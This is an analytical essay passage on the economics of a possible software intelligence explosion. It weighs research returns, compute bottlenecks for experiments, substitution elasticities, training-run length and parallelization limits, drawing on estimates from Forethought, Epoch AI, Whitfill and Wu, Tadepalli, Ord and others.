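Ord notes that growth models of AI research usually describe only this process. In his view, they model an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a "labour explosion", rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards them as something of a lower bound, because an AI system could always work on becoming more intelligent as well. He thinks nobody has yet modeled an explosion in intelligence itself.

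The cost of running AI has been falling partly because hardware has improved, and that part of the decline would not continue on a fixed stock of chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an estimate that excludes hardware improvements. The estimate is based on the prices of open-weight models that reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and implies that inference becomes about 3.2 times as efficient each year.

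Chan and colleagues point out that, after full automation, efficiency gains even at their current pace would expand an automated workforce 100-fold, which took the US research workforce seven decades. At 3.2-fold a year, the expansion would take almost four years. That rate may overstate the gains for research, because reaching an old exam score with a smaller model is easier than making the best available model cheaper to run.

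Inference also has nearer limits than training. If the code that runs a model uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity, improving the code can at most double the output. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes how such limits could produce a "growth spurt" that soon ends. If half of a system's running cost comes from a process that AI can improve and half from one it can't, making the first process ten times as efficient cuts the total cost by 45 percent. A further tenfold improvement cuts it by only another 4.5 percent of the original cost. AI is likely to help most with this kind of optimization because the results are easy to check, so a burst of early progress there would be weak evidence of a lasting acceleration.

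### Can more copies replace better ones?

Tadepalli objects to the growth model's assumption that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. This assumption implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's alternative divides research into many tasks and defines capability as the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency as the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of inference compute.

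The tasks are complements, meaning that a project needs all of them and extra work on one only partly makes up for too little work on another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits output. Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61, which leads to two requirements.

Self-sustaining acceleration needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough, and the slower of the two limits it. If only efficiency improves, the company gets huge amounts of work on the tasks that AI can already do, while people remain the bottleneck on the others. Capability gains alone let AI take over more tasks, but a fixed supply of AI labor is then spread across all of them.

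Tadepalli turns each requirement into a return that has to be above 1, as r does in the standard model. Combining the inference estimate with three estimates from training, he finds that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year, so the return is 1.07. This return, too, counts only people as research input. Substituting the threefold growth that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses for people and compute together would lower it to about 0.84.

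For capability, Tadepalli starts with METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 percent of the growth to software. From the human completion times of the 96 tasks in METR's test, he estimates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the remaining research work. Software alone would then shrink the share of work that only people can do by almost 70 percent a year. This gives a return of 3.45, well above the threshold.

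His simulations, which draw all the inputs from ranges meant to cover the published evidence, give these results:

| | Median | 95 percent interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return for efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56 percent |
| Return for capability | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85 percent |
| The lower of the two | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49 percent |

Tadepalli warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion. The comparison between the two returns is firmer, since efficiency has the lower return in 80 percent of simulations. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency is improving accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty in the outcome. Acceleration happens in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

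The estimated return for capability may be too high, because test tasks have clear instructions and a known end, and real research may contain many more long tasks than METR's collection does. But with the slowest rate of automation in Tadepalli's range and his central values for everything else, the return would still be about 1.4. The estimate also depends on the scaling law. The 46 percent comes from Whitfill and colleagues, who used the slope between training compute and time horizon to separate software from compute, so an error in that slope would also make the return for capability wrong.

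The model also doesn't fully answer the objection about Radford. Tadepalli treats doing a task better and doing more of it as equivalent, so many copies of a weak AI system can replace a strong one on any task the weak one can do at all. Whether a thousand mediocre research proposals are worth one excellent one depends on whether writing proposals counts as a task the weak system can already do.

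Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubted that running large numbers of agents in parallel would bring dramatic gains. METR's NanoGPT test gives his view limited support, since the agents' progress flattened as they spent more. For the same reason, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes the loop through cheaper inference as weak at present.

The paper also suggests measuring AI labor as K × C^γ, where K is the compute that runs the AI researchers, C is their capability and γ sets the value of capability relative to more copies. Older estimates of the trade-off between training and inference compute put γ at about 0.15 to 0.3 on the ECI scale. One ECI point would then be equivalent to having 16 to 35 percent more copies, and a doubling of training efficiency, which adds 4.5 points, to having two to four times as many. If this is right, the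 growth model's assumption that research effort rises in proportion to A is, if anything, conservative for a company whose research is done entirely by AI. But the range is very rough because it comes from dividing the results of two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models. It also can't apply to tasks that a weaker model never gets right, however many copies work on them.

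At an actual company, the effect of better AI researchers also depends on how much of its research spending goes to running them. If r is 1, the loop sustains itself only if that share is above 51 percent, even with a γ of 0.3. With a γ of 0.15, the share would have to be slightly above 100 percent, which is impossible. AI companies don't publish this share, and they also need compute to test what their researchers propose.

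## Would a shortage of computing power for experiments stop automated research?

Automation can give an AI company many more researchers, but it doesn't add chips for running their experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this the best objection to a software intelligence explosion, but argues against it.

A skeptic can grant that AI systems would design every experiment well and stop the hopeless ones early. Once they have cut this waste, the number of experiments they can run depends on the number of chips. Ideas get harder to find, so each gain takes more experiments than the last, and progress slows however many researchers there are.

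### How much compute goes into research?

AI companies already use far more compute to work out what to train than to train the models they release. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 spending from press reports about documents the company had shown to investors. The reports gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, but the $1 billion was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts the full research cost at $2 billion and the total at $5 billion. The final training runs of the models OpenAI released around that time, including GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, cost about a tenth of that total.

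*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) makes the same comparison for two much smaller Chinese companies, which disclosed their spending when they went public.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6 percent |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3 percent |
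| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6 percent |

Some of the rest went to generating synthetic data and training models that were never released, rather than to experiments. Experiments also account for a smaller share of the operations than of the dollars spent, because they tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a rough estimate for one family of models, Hailuo, and falls to 12.2 percent without it.

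Still, companies find this exploratory work valuable. A company with a fixed stock of chips also couldn't free up much compute for it by canceling its final training runs. In 2024, doing so would have given OpenAI about 11 percent more compute for exploratory work.

Full automation would leave each researcher with very little compute. If OpenAI's other $4.5 billion had all gone to experiments by 2,000 researchers, each would have had $2.25 million worth of compute for the year. With two million automated researchers, the low end of the estimate by Chan and colleagues, each would have had $2,250, which pays for about seven weeks on one graphics processor at $2 an hour.

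### How hard is the limit?

How much this matters depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Economists often describe such trade-offs with a production function in which the elasticity of substitution is constant:

research output = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here K is experiment compute and L is research labor, human or automated, both measured so that today's level is 1. The weight a is the percentage by which output rises when compute rises 1 percent from today's level. The parameter ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other, and it determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

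If ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and the inputs are complements. Take equal weights, a ρ of −0.2 and compute fixed at 1. As L grows without limit, L^−0.2 shrinks toward zero and only the compute term remains:

0.5^(−5) = 32

Unlimited research labor would therefore make research at most 32 times as productive as it is now. The table shows how this limit changes with ρ, assuming fixed compute and equal weights on labor and compute. Outputs are multiples of today's.

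| ρ | σ | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |

The rows hardly differ at ten times today's labor, but they differ widely at a thousand times, roughly the increase that full automation might bring.

According to Forethought, estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between 2 and 100. Researchers at Epoch AI had based their version of the objection on a study of US manufacturing that found a σ of 0.7 between labor and capital. They argued that a σ this low would end a software explosion before efficiency had risen tenfold.

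The ceiling also depends on the weights, which Forethought set at one half for simplicity. If salaries make up about a third of costs, as in the previous section's estimate, the weight on compute should be closer to two thirds. The ceiling then falls from 32 to 7.6 with a ρ of −0.2, and from 5.7 to 2.8 with a ρ of −0.4.

Progress could still come in a burst even if there is a ceiling on how much automated labor can speed up research. Suppose efficiency now doubles in eight months, λ and β are both 1, and a company suddenly gets unlimited automated labor with a 32-fold ceiling on the speedup. The first doubling takes about a week, and each later one takes twice as long as the last. After 16 months efficiency has risen 64-fold, and later doublings take longer than they did before automation. With a ceiling of 5.7, efficiency rises eightfold in ten months and the next doubling takes 11 months.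 Either burst would be a large change for the world, but not self-sustaining acceleration.

Models of AI progress differ widely in how they treat experiments. The simplest version of the growth model leaves them out, as does Tadepalli's model, in which σ relates research tasks to one another. Whitfill and colleagues made experiment compute the only input to algorithmic progress in their forecast of time horizons, partly to keep the model simple. Adding automated researchers would therefore not speed up algorithmic progress in their model.

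### Evidence from AI companies' budgets

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the first estimate of σ for AI research itself. It uses 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year.

Their method infers σ from how companies respond to prices. A company that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will choose its inputs so that

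ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

where w is the wage and p is the price of compute. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a company with a σ of 2 will use four times as much compute per researcher. With a σ of 0.5, it will use only 1.4 times as much.

Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers. If σ is above 1, companies respond by buying so much more compute that its share of spending rises, and if σ is below 1, the share falls. In the data, the share rose. Whitfill and Wu's baseline estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so by this measure compute and labor are strong substitutes.

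Their second version assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Its input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford:

number of experiments = x × (research compute / training compute)

The factor x allows for learning from smaller runs. If an experiment a thousandth the size of the final training run is informative enough, x is 1,000. This version gave a σ of −0.10. The theory rules out negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding near-frontier experiments would not speed up progress.

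The results differ because the price of an operation fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose. If operations become half as expensive but the largest training run grows tenfold, an experiment that uses a fixed fraction of that run's compute costs five times as much. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, which suggests that compute is replacing the alternative if its price is falling, but that companies can't do without it if its price is rising.

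Whitfill and Wu then worked out what each result would mean for a company that had fully automated its research on a fixed stock of chips. In the terms of the growth model:

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | r above 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | r multiplied by the weight on labor above 1 |
| σ below 1 | β below 0 |

The middle row requires r to be above 3 if labor has a weight of one third. The last row requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves, in which case a fixed staff of people could also set off an explosion. Whitfill and Wu found that fairly implausible.

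There is some reason to prefer the second version, because accounting for training compute should not change the estimate of σ if the baseline is right, yet the estimate falls from 2.58 to about zero. However, the second version depends more on weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, although it is one of the two inputs whose effects the calculation is meant to compare. It also partly accounts for the second version's very close fit to the data.

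The ratio of a third is doubtful even for OpenAI in 2024. It comes from the same reported categories that Epoch AI combined because OpenAI hasn't explained how it separates training from research. By Epoch AI's count, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research and development as on final training runs. An error in the ratio wouldn't affect σ if the true ratio stayed constant, but both estimates could be wrong if it changed as the companies grew.

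The other data are rough too. The headcounts include staff who do no research, many of the wage figures come from job postings and salary websites, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess which chips each company was using. When they restricted the sample to 2020 and later, the estimates became 1.49 and −0.77. The first is less than one standard error above 1.

A later re-estimate accounted for better software, which gets more out of each operation and so makes the effective price of compute fall faster than its market price. When efficiency was assumed to double every eight months, the baseline estimate of σ dropped to 0.89. That would make compute and labor weak complements, though the estimate is only about one standard error below 1.

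This correction seems incomplete, because it adjusts only the price. If each operation accomplishes more, the companies' effective quantity of compute has also grown faster than the raw figures show. Adjusting both should bring the estimate closer to 1 but not below it. This kind of adjustment doesn't change the estimate for frontier experiments, because software progress affects research compute and training compute equally.

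### Would automated researchers find ways around the limit?

Forethought gives several reasons to expect compute to limit AI research less than the figures for manufacturing suggest. One is that those figures come from data in which the ratio of labor to capital typically varied by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Longer-run studies also tend to find higher values of σ, perhaps because businesses eventually invent ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Fast-thinking AI systems might make such changes to research within weeks.

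That is a good reason not to apply a manufacturing estimate to AI research, but uncertainty doesn't by itself raise the ceiling. A curve that fits small changes could be too optimistic or too pessimistic about large ones. New ways of doing research might also need testing.

Forethought also finds the low ceilings implausible in themselves. A ceiling of 5.7 means that trillions of superintelligent researchers couldn't make software progress even six times as fast as now, although they could improve every part of a company's software, think of much better ideas and end failing experiments sooner. Forethought considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 doubtful, but accepts that a skeptic could defend a low ceiling.

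The field's history provides a less subjective test. Since 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet set off the current boom, the compute available for AI experiments has grown by roughly eight orders of magnitude, and the number of researchers by perhaps three or four. If compute and researchers were strong complements, such uneven growth should have made one of them almost useless at some point.

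The production function can be tested against the years around AlexNet, assuming the field then had a hundred-millionth of today's compute and a thousandth of today's researchers. With equal weights today and a ρ of −0.4, doubling the number of researchers would have raised output by less than 1 percent. With a ρ of −0.2, the gain would have been about 6 percent. It is hard to believe that extra researchers were worth so little. A similar argument applies to researchers' speed today. Chan and colleagues expect that progress would slow dramatically if researchers were ten times slower, and it would be a strange coincidence if extra speed stopped helping at exactly the human level.

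The historical argument is much weaker if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments. The number of these experiments has not increased a hundred-million-fold, because the largest training runs grew along with the supply of compute. The disagreement therefore depends on whether experiments have to keep growing with the models.

#### Can small experiments replace large ones?

Scaling laws are the best-known example of learning about large training runs from small ones, and Hoffmann and colleagues used them this way to choose Chinchilla's size. A training-compute scaling law can help reduce software recalcitrance because it lets researchers judge a method without running it at full scale.

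In the same episode, small runs also led Kaplan and colleagues to give mistaken advice on model size, which others followed for about two years. Researchers might have caught the mistake earlier by thinking more carefully, but it took hundreds more training runs.

AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* were uncertain how far many small experiments could replace large ones. Some algorithms work well only at large scales, as the switch to the Transformer suggests. The researchers also identified savings that don't depend on extrapolating from small experiments, such as eliminating subtle bugs, allocating resources better and analyzing results faster.

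In Whitfill and Wu's second version, learning from smaller runs raises x. A one-time improvement in x gives a one-time boost, so for progress to keep accelerating on fixed compute, AI systems would have to keep finding ways to learn from ever smaller fractions of a frontier run. Below some size, a run must contain no useful information about the frontier, but nobody knows how close researchers already are to that size.

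#### Can better researchers choose better experiments?

Most estimates of σ describe what happens when a business hires more workers, not when its workers become smarter or faster. Forethought expects less of a bottleneck when workers improve in these ways, because a good researcher can get more out of the same experiments. It cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one.

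If that is right, differences in ability among people who already work at AI companies are enough to exceed the 5.7-fold ceiling. But eight guesses are weak evidence, and the respondents were imagining an entire company of exceptional people, which no one has observed. Also, when current theory can't predict a method's effect at large scale, a better researcher may propose a better method but still has to wait for the test result.

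#### Do experiments get cheaper as software improves?

Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient. A company that doubles its efficiency can repeat an old experiment with half the compute. It could then run twice as many automated researchers and twice as many experiments, so research output would double regardless of σ, and the condition for acceleration would again be that r is above 1.

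This is Forethought's most important reply if it works, because the objection assumes that one of the inputs is fixed. Chan and colleagues explain that it might not work if experiments have to keep up with the frontier model, because efficiency gains would then help both in the same proportion and the number of experiments would stay the same.

Suppose a company has 1,000 units of compute. It uses 100 to train its frontier model and the other 900 to run 900 experiments, each at 1 percent of the frontier model's scale. Then its software becomes twice as efficient.

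| What the company needs to test | Compute per experiment | Number of experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 1 unit | 900 |
| Methods at the old level of capability | 0.5 units | 1,800 |
| Methods at 1 percent of the new frontier | 1 unit | 900 |

In the last row, the company uses the gain to train a better model with the same 100 units. It runs more sophisticated experiments than before, but not more of them.

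The company could avoid this for a while by not trying to build a more capable model. It could use its efficiency gains to train and run the same model with less compute, which would give it more automated researchers and let each test use less compute. That would be closer to what Ord calls an efficiency explosion than to a rapid rise in intelligence. The company could later use its improved methods for a much larger effective training run, but it would only then learn how well they work at that scale.

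Forethought also argues that if near-frontier experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past decade, and it hasn't. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute in that time, so the world can now run fewer of these experiments than before.

The answer is not decisive, because companies may have kept running the experiments they needed. A company that spends $100 million on a training run, up from $1 million, can still spend $50 million on 500 experiments, each a thousandth the size of the run. Rapid growth in spending made that possible, and that growth would end if the stock of chips stayed fixed. The number of experiments at the few companies working at the frontier may also matter more than the world total.

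Some improvements need few experiments or none. Forethought mentions better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. Chan and colleagues add that companies might move toward research that relies less on compute. A production function with a single σ describes a process in which every step is necessary, but there may be several routes to better AI, and researchers would take the one least limited by compute. It is uncertain how far those routes go, and the gains from improvements that leave the underlying model unchanged may run out sooner than the gains from producing a better model.

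Forethought's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. In that range, limited compute would hardly slow the early stages of an explosion, but could become a major constraint after automated labor had grown by several orders of magnitude. Forethought gives a 10 to 40 percent probability that effective training compute will rise at least 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed, and say the limited data suggest that a software explosion isn't possible if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs. Their description seems fairer. The simple version of the bottleneck, in which raw compute is the scarce input, fits the field's history poorly, but none of the replies rules out the version in which experiments must be run at near-frontier scale.

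### Would more agents do different research?

Computing power for experiments might not be the only limit on a large automated workforce. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models are improving themselves but expects progress to look more linear than exponential. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he argues that the process loses more to friction and repetition as companies add compute and agents.

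Lambert's first reason is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving a single measure, such as the loss on a test set, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. He compares the present excitement with AutoML, an earlier field that tried to find model designs and settings automatically. AutoML attracted enormous interest while he was a doctoral student but never changed how he did his job.

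Second, Lambert thinks each additional parallel agent will help less. A researcher who manages three or four agents gains a great deal, and some can make good use of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. The agents are also similar, so they tend to come up with similar solutions. He expects the intuition of a few top researchers and the time needed for experiments to determine how fast research moves.

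He illustrates this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a share s of a job can be divided among n workers and the rest can't, then

speedup = 1 / (1 − s + s/n)

If 90 percent of the work can be divided among agents, a thousand agents do the job 9.9 times as fast as one, and the speedup can't exceed 10 times however many are added. The formula is the same as the earlier production function with a ρ of −1, a weight of 0.1 on the fixed input and the number of agents, n, in place of L. Amdahl's law gives the speedup for an assumed share of divisible work, but it can't be used to find the actual share in AI research.

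Lambert's third reason is that people at AI companies decide who gets compute. Agents today make improvements using less than about $1 million worth of resources a day. He doubts that companies will give AI systems billions of dollars' worth of compute to run experiments from start to finish.

These frictions are likely to matter a lot while people supervise the work, even at a company with plenty of compute. Some would disappear under full automation, because AI systems would come up with the tasks and could manage other agents. But the agents might still be similar to one another. GPT-5.5's many similar attempts in METR's NanoGPT test look like the repetition Lambert describes. Better models may produce more varied ideas, but running more copies of the same model won't necessarily do so.

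### Experiments that could settle the question

Historical budgets are a poor way to measure σ, because companies chose their staff and compute together while prices, training runs and methods were changing. Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomized trials instead. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute, or use AI labor as a cheaper substitute for extra staff. It would be easier still to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with, for example, twice the people or twice the compute, although that would measure opinion.

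In a simple trial, some teams would get more labor, some more compute, some both and some neither. If labor and compute are strong complements, either one alone will help much less than the two together. The changes would have to be large to be informative. With ten times the labor, a ρ of 0 gives 3.2 times the output and a ρ of −0.4 gives 2.4 times, and variation between teams could easily hide that difference. With a thousand times the labor, the figures are 32 and 4.9.

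A company might be able to give a team a thousand times as many agents, which it could not do with people. If the agents' progress leveled off during the trial, the company could give them more compute for experiments. If progress then resumed, compute was the constraint, but if it didn't, the agents had probably run out of useful ideas.

A different kind of test would help decide between Whitfill and Wu's two versions. Researchers could try many training methods at a series of scales and record the smallest run size that reliably predicts which methods work best in the largest run. If that size stays roughly constant as the largest run grows, raw compute is the right input, and the same amount of compute will allow more experiments as software improves. If it grows in proportion to the largest run, the right input is the number of near-frontier experiments. Only a few companies have enough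 compute to do this near the frontier, but they probably already have many of the results from the smaller runs they did before training their past models.

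## How much does the time needed to train models limit the loop?

Even a company with plenty of compute for experiments has to train a new model before a better training method improves the AI systems that do its research. At the frontier, that takes months. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days on about 25,000 chips, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* In September 2026, Chan and colleagues wrote that training runs can take three months or more, citing a July 2025 analysis by Epoch AI. They knew of no direct evidence on how much training time slows research.

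Release dates overstate the delay before a new model can contribute to AI research, because a company can use it internally before announcing it. Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and the public announcement.

The length of a run is also partly a choice. *The Longest Training Run*, an earlier report by Epoch AI, treats it as a problem of meeting a deadline: a developer who starts early can train for longer, while one who starts late has better hardware and algorithms. Suppose that effective compute per day of training grows at a steady exponential rate g, and that the developer can't upgrade anything during the run. A run of length T that ends at the deadline then delivers effective compute in proportion to

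T × e^(−gT)

which is highest when T = 1/g. If efficiency grows threefold a year and computing power fourfold, the best length is just under five months. With a fixed stock of chips only efficiency grows, and the best length is 11 months. If automated research then made efficiency grow ten times as fast, it would drop to 33 days. A company whose software is improving faster therefore has a reason to shorten its runs, but doing so has a cost.

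Suppose a company's training runs take 90 days and its researchers double algorithmic efficiency. The table shows what the company can do with that gain on the same chips, assuming the earlier rate of 4.5 ECI points per doubling of effective compute.

| Use of the gain | Length of the run | Effective compute | Gain in capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on speed | 45 days | 1× | none |
| Half on each | 64 days | 1.4× | about 2 points |
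| All on capability | 90 days | 2× | 4.5 points |

### How much slower would an explosion be?

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025) uses this trade-off to estimate the delay. It starts from a rough estimate that, after full automation, software must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. For the whole loop to run twice as fast, training must also take half as long, so the company uses a sixth doubling to shorten training. Progress still accelerates, but about 20 percent more slowly. In an aggressive scenario where one doubling would be enough without retraining, the company needs two.

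The 20 percent looks too low, because the sixth doubling has a cost of its own. In the growth model it makes later ideas harder to find, and since it adds nothing to capability, it brings no extra research effort to compensate. If effort rises in proportion to the effective compute behind the latest model, the number of doublings needed is

- 1 / (λ − β) if the length of runs stays the same
- (1 + λ) / (λ − β) if it has to halve each time the pace doubles

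With λ = 1 and β = 0.8, the first expression gives five and the second gives ten. Both are positive only if λ is greater than β, so Forethought's main conclusion still holds that progress accelerates if r is above 1.

Forethought also built a spreadsheet model of a more sudden scenario. In it, full automation arrives while training runs still take 100 days, and software efficiency initially doubles about every month, roughly ten times as fast as in early 2025. The table shows how many months pass before software efficiency becomes infinite in the model. In practice, it would reach some limit that the model leaves out.

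| Doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, first run of 30 days | Retraining, first run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the intelligence explosion take two to three and a half times as long. Forethought concludes that the explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months if training runs still take 100 days when it begins, unless companies can get large gains without retraining. Waiting for training runs causes only some of the delay. The version with retraining also uses half of the compute for training, which leaves only half for finding better algorithms.

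In the spreadsheet, the company trains its AI continuously, so each improvement starts to help immediately instead of when a training run ends. This lenient assumption is why efficiency can still become infinite in every case.

### Growth in steps

Ord shows that if each improvement has to wait for the next model, and every round of the loop takes the same time, capability can grow faster than any exponential but can't reach a vertical asymptote, a date by which it exceeds every finite level. This is because only a finite number of rounds fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount.

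Suppose capability A starts at 1 and research adds A²/4 every three months. In the smooth version, every small gain immediately speeds up the next one, and A = 1/(1 − t/4) after t quarters. In the stepwise version, a new model arrives every three months and research proceeds at the old model's pace until then:

new A = A + A²/4

The first round adds 0.25. The second adds 1.25²/4, or 0.39, and the third adds 0.67.

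| Month | Smooth growth | Growth in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.64 |
| 9 | 4 | 2.31 |
| 12 | infinite | 3.65 |
| 18 | – | 19 |
| 24 | – | 3,200 |

The two versions barely differ after one round, but by month 12 the smooth one has broken down and the stepwise one has less than quadrupled. The steps eventually become enormous, and A is about 2.6 million at month 27.

A vertical asymptote requires rounds to shorten quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. If the first round takes 12 months and each later round takes half as long as the last, all the rounds take 24 months in total. If the rounds instead take 12, 6, 4, 3 months and so on (12 divided by the number of the round), ten rounds take 35 months, a hundred take 62, and the total grows without limit. The size of the gains hardly matters. In the first case, gaining one unit of capability per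 round is enough to produce an asymptote, while in the second case no finite gains are large enough.

Ord doubts that the time each generation takes can get arbitrarily close to zero. Once it stops shrinking, growth becomes exponential if every generation multiplies capability by the same factor. He therefore finds it plausible that an explosion would have several phases. Progress would speed up while automation shortened each generation, continue as a very fast exponential, and level off as software approached its limits. In July 2026, Ord told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that self-improvement probably won't start an intelligence explosion, though he still finds one credible.

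A company could also keep the rounds long on purpose. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models ways of pacing AI development, includes a rule under which a lab does its research with the model it had some months earlier.

### Can companies improve models without a full training run?

The loop's generation time depends on what it improves. Ord's examples range from decades, for a successor to the lithography machines that print advanced chips, to seconds, for changes to the scaffold around a model.

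The evidence is strongest for further training of an existing model. OpenAI's o3 scored 22 ECI points higher than GPT-4o despite a similar pretraining loss. At 4.5 points per doubling of effective compute, that gain is equivalent to a 30-fold increase. The comparison isn't controlled, since similar losses don't prove that the two models came from the same pretraining run. Reinforcement learning also takes time. If each task takes the model ten hours, 100 successive rounds of practice and updating take at least six weeks. This stage could become slow as models take on longer tasks.

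The tools around a model can be improved much faster than a new model can be trained. Chan and colleagues cite a 2023 paper titled *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. But the loop requires a long series of such gains on the same model, which Ord thinks is unlikely. An agent that repeatedly redesigns its own scaffold might improve it somewhat, but he expects the gains to run out quickly if the model inside stays the same.

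Faster inference gives a company more automated researchers as soon as it installs the new code. On the earlier estimate, inference efficiency improves 3.2-fold a year, or by about a third during a three-month training run. If research went ten times as fast, it would improve 18-fold in the same three months. Full automation would remove the human bottleneck in Tadepalli's model, so faster inference could then do a lot to keep the loop going between runs, at least until inference efficiency reached its limits, which are fairly near.

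The last possibility is to make the runs shorter. Transformer quotes an estimate that an H100, a later chip, is about three times as good as the ones that trained GPT-4. With 200,000 H100s and perfect division of the work, a company could repeat GPT-4's training in about four days. Frontier runs take months because companies use their extra computing power to train better models. During an explosion, they might instead train several modestly better models in the time one large improvement would have taken.

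### Steps that have to happen in order

More chips can shorten a training run only up to a point, because each update to a network's parameters starts from the result of the previous one. If a run needs 100,000 updates and each takes at least five seconds, it can't finish in much less than six days, however many chips the company has. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that many other problems are inherently serial too, including mathematical reasoning and sequential decision-making. AI research surely involves a lot of both.

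In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Philip Trammell (2026) extends the point from training runs to research as a whole. He rejects the growth model's assumption that any number of researchers can usefully work at once. No number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they would have to find, make and test changes over several rounds. A good simulator of the production line would let them test more changes at once. He calls such tools "parallelization technology". In his model, research effort is limited by the number of researchers available or by the number who can usefully work at once with this technology, whichever is smaller.

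It is fairly easy to add this to the growth model. Suppose the number of researchers who can usefully work at the same time rises as A^π. When that number is the limit, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(πλ − β), so progress accelerates only if

π × r > 1

If π is 1 or more, the limit on how many agents can usefully work at once rises at least as fast as the supply of automated researchers, and the usual result holds. If π is below 1 but above 1/r, progress still accelerates, but more slowly. At exactly 1/r, it settles into exponential growth. For progress to accelerate, each doubling of efficiency would have to raise the limit by more than 78 percent if r is 1.2, or by more than 44 percent if r is 1.9.

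Trammell writes that researchers have barely studied this parameter. He thinks a shortage of research inputs has usually been the tighter limit, so historical estimates of r provide little information about it. He also expects a large one-time gain when AI systems take over from people, because new agents can start with the same knowledge as existing ones, without years of education, and can share code and experiment logs. That gain doesn't settle whether the limit would keep rising afterward. He suggests giving ever larger groups of agents the same problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT, for the same length of time to see when additional agents mostly repeat each other's work. Researchers could then repeat the test with better coordination tools to see how far that point moves.

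### A lower chance of acceleration, or a lower top speed?

When researchers switch to a new kind of model, they have little data about how to use it, which slows them down. In its article on data bottlenecks, Forethought argues that because this happens with every switch, the delay makes every step longer without changing whether each step is faster than the one before. The same argument applies to training time.

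This works for training as long as runs get shorter along with everything else. If they can't, the steps stop getting faster, but they can still get bigger. Suppose research effort rises only when a new model arrives, every T months, and each new model benefits from all the improvements found by then. The growth model then gives

(Aₙ₊₁ / Aₙ)^β = 1 + c × T × Aₙ^(λ−β)

where Aₙ is efficiency when model n arrives and c is a constant. If r is above 1, the exponent λ − β is positive, and each model's time in use multiplies efficiency by more than the last one's did. If r is below 1, the multiple shrinks. The value of T affects the size of the multiple but not whether it grows.

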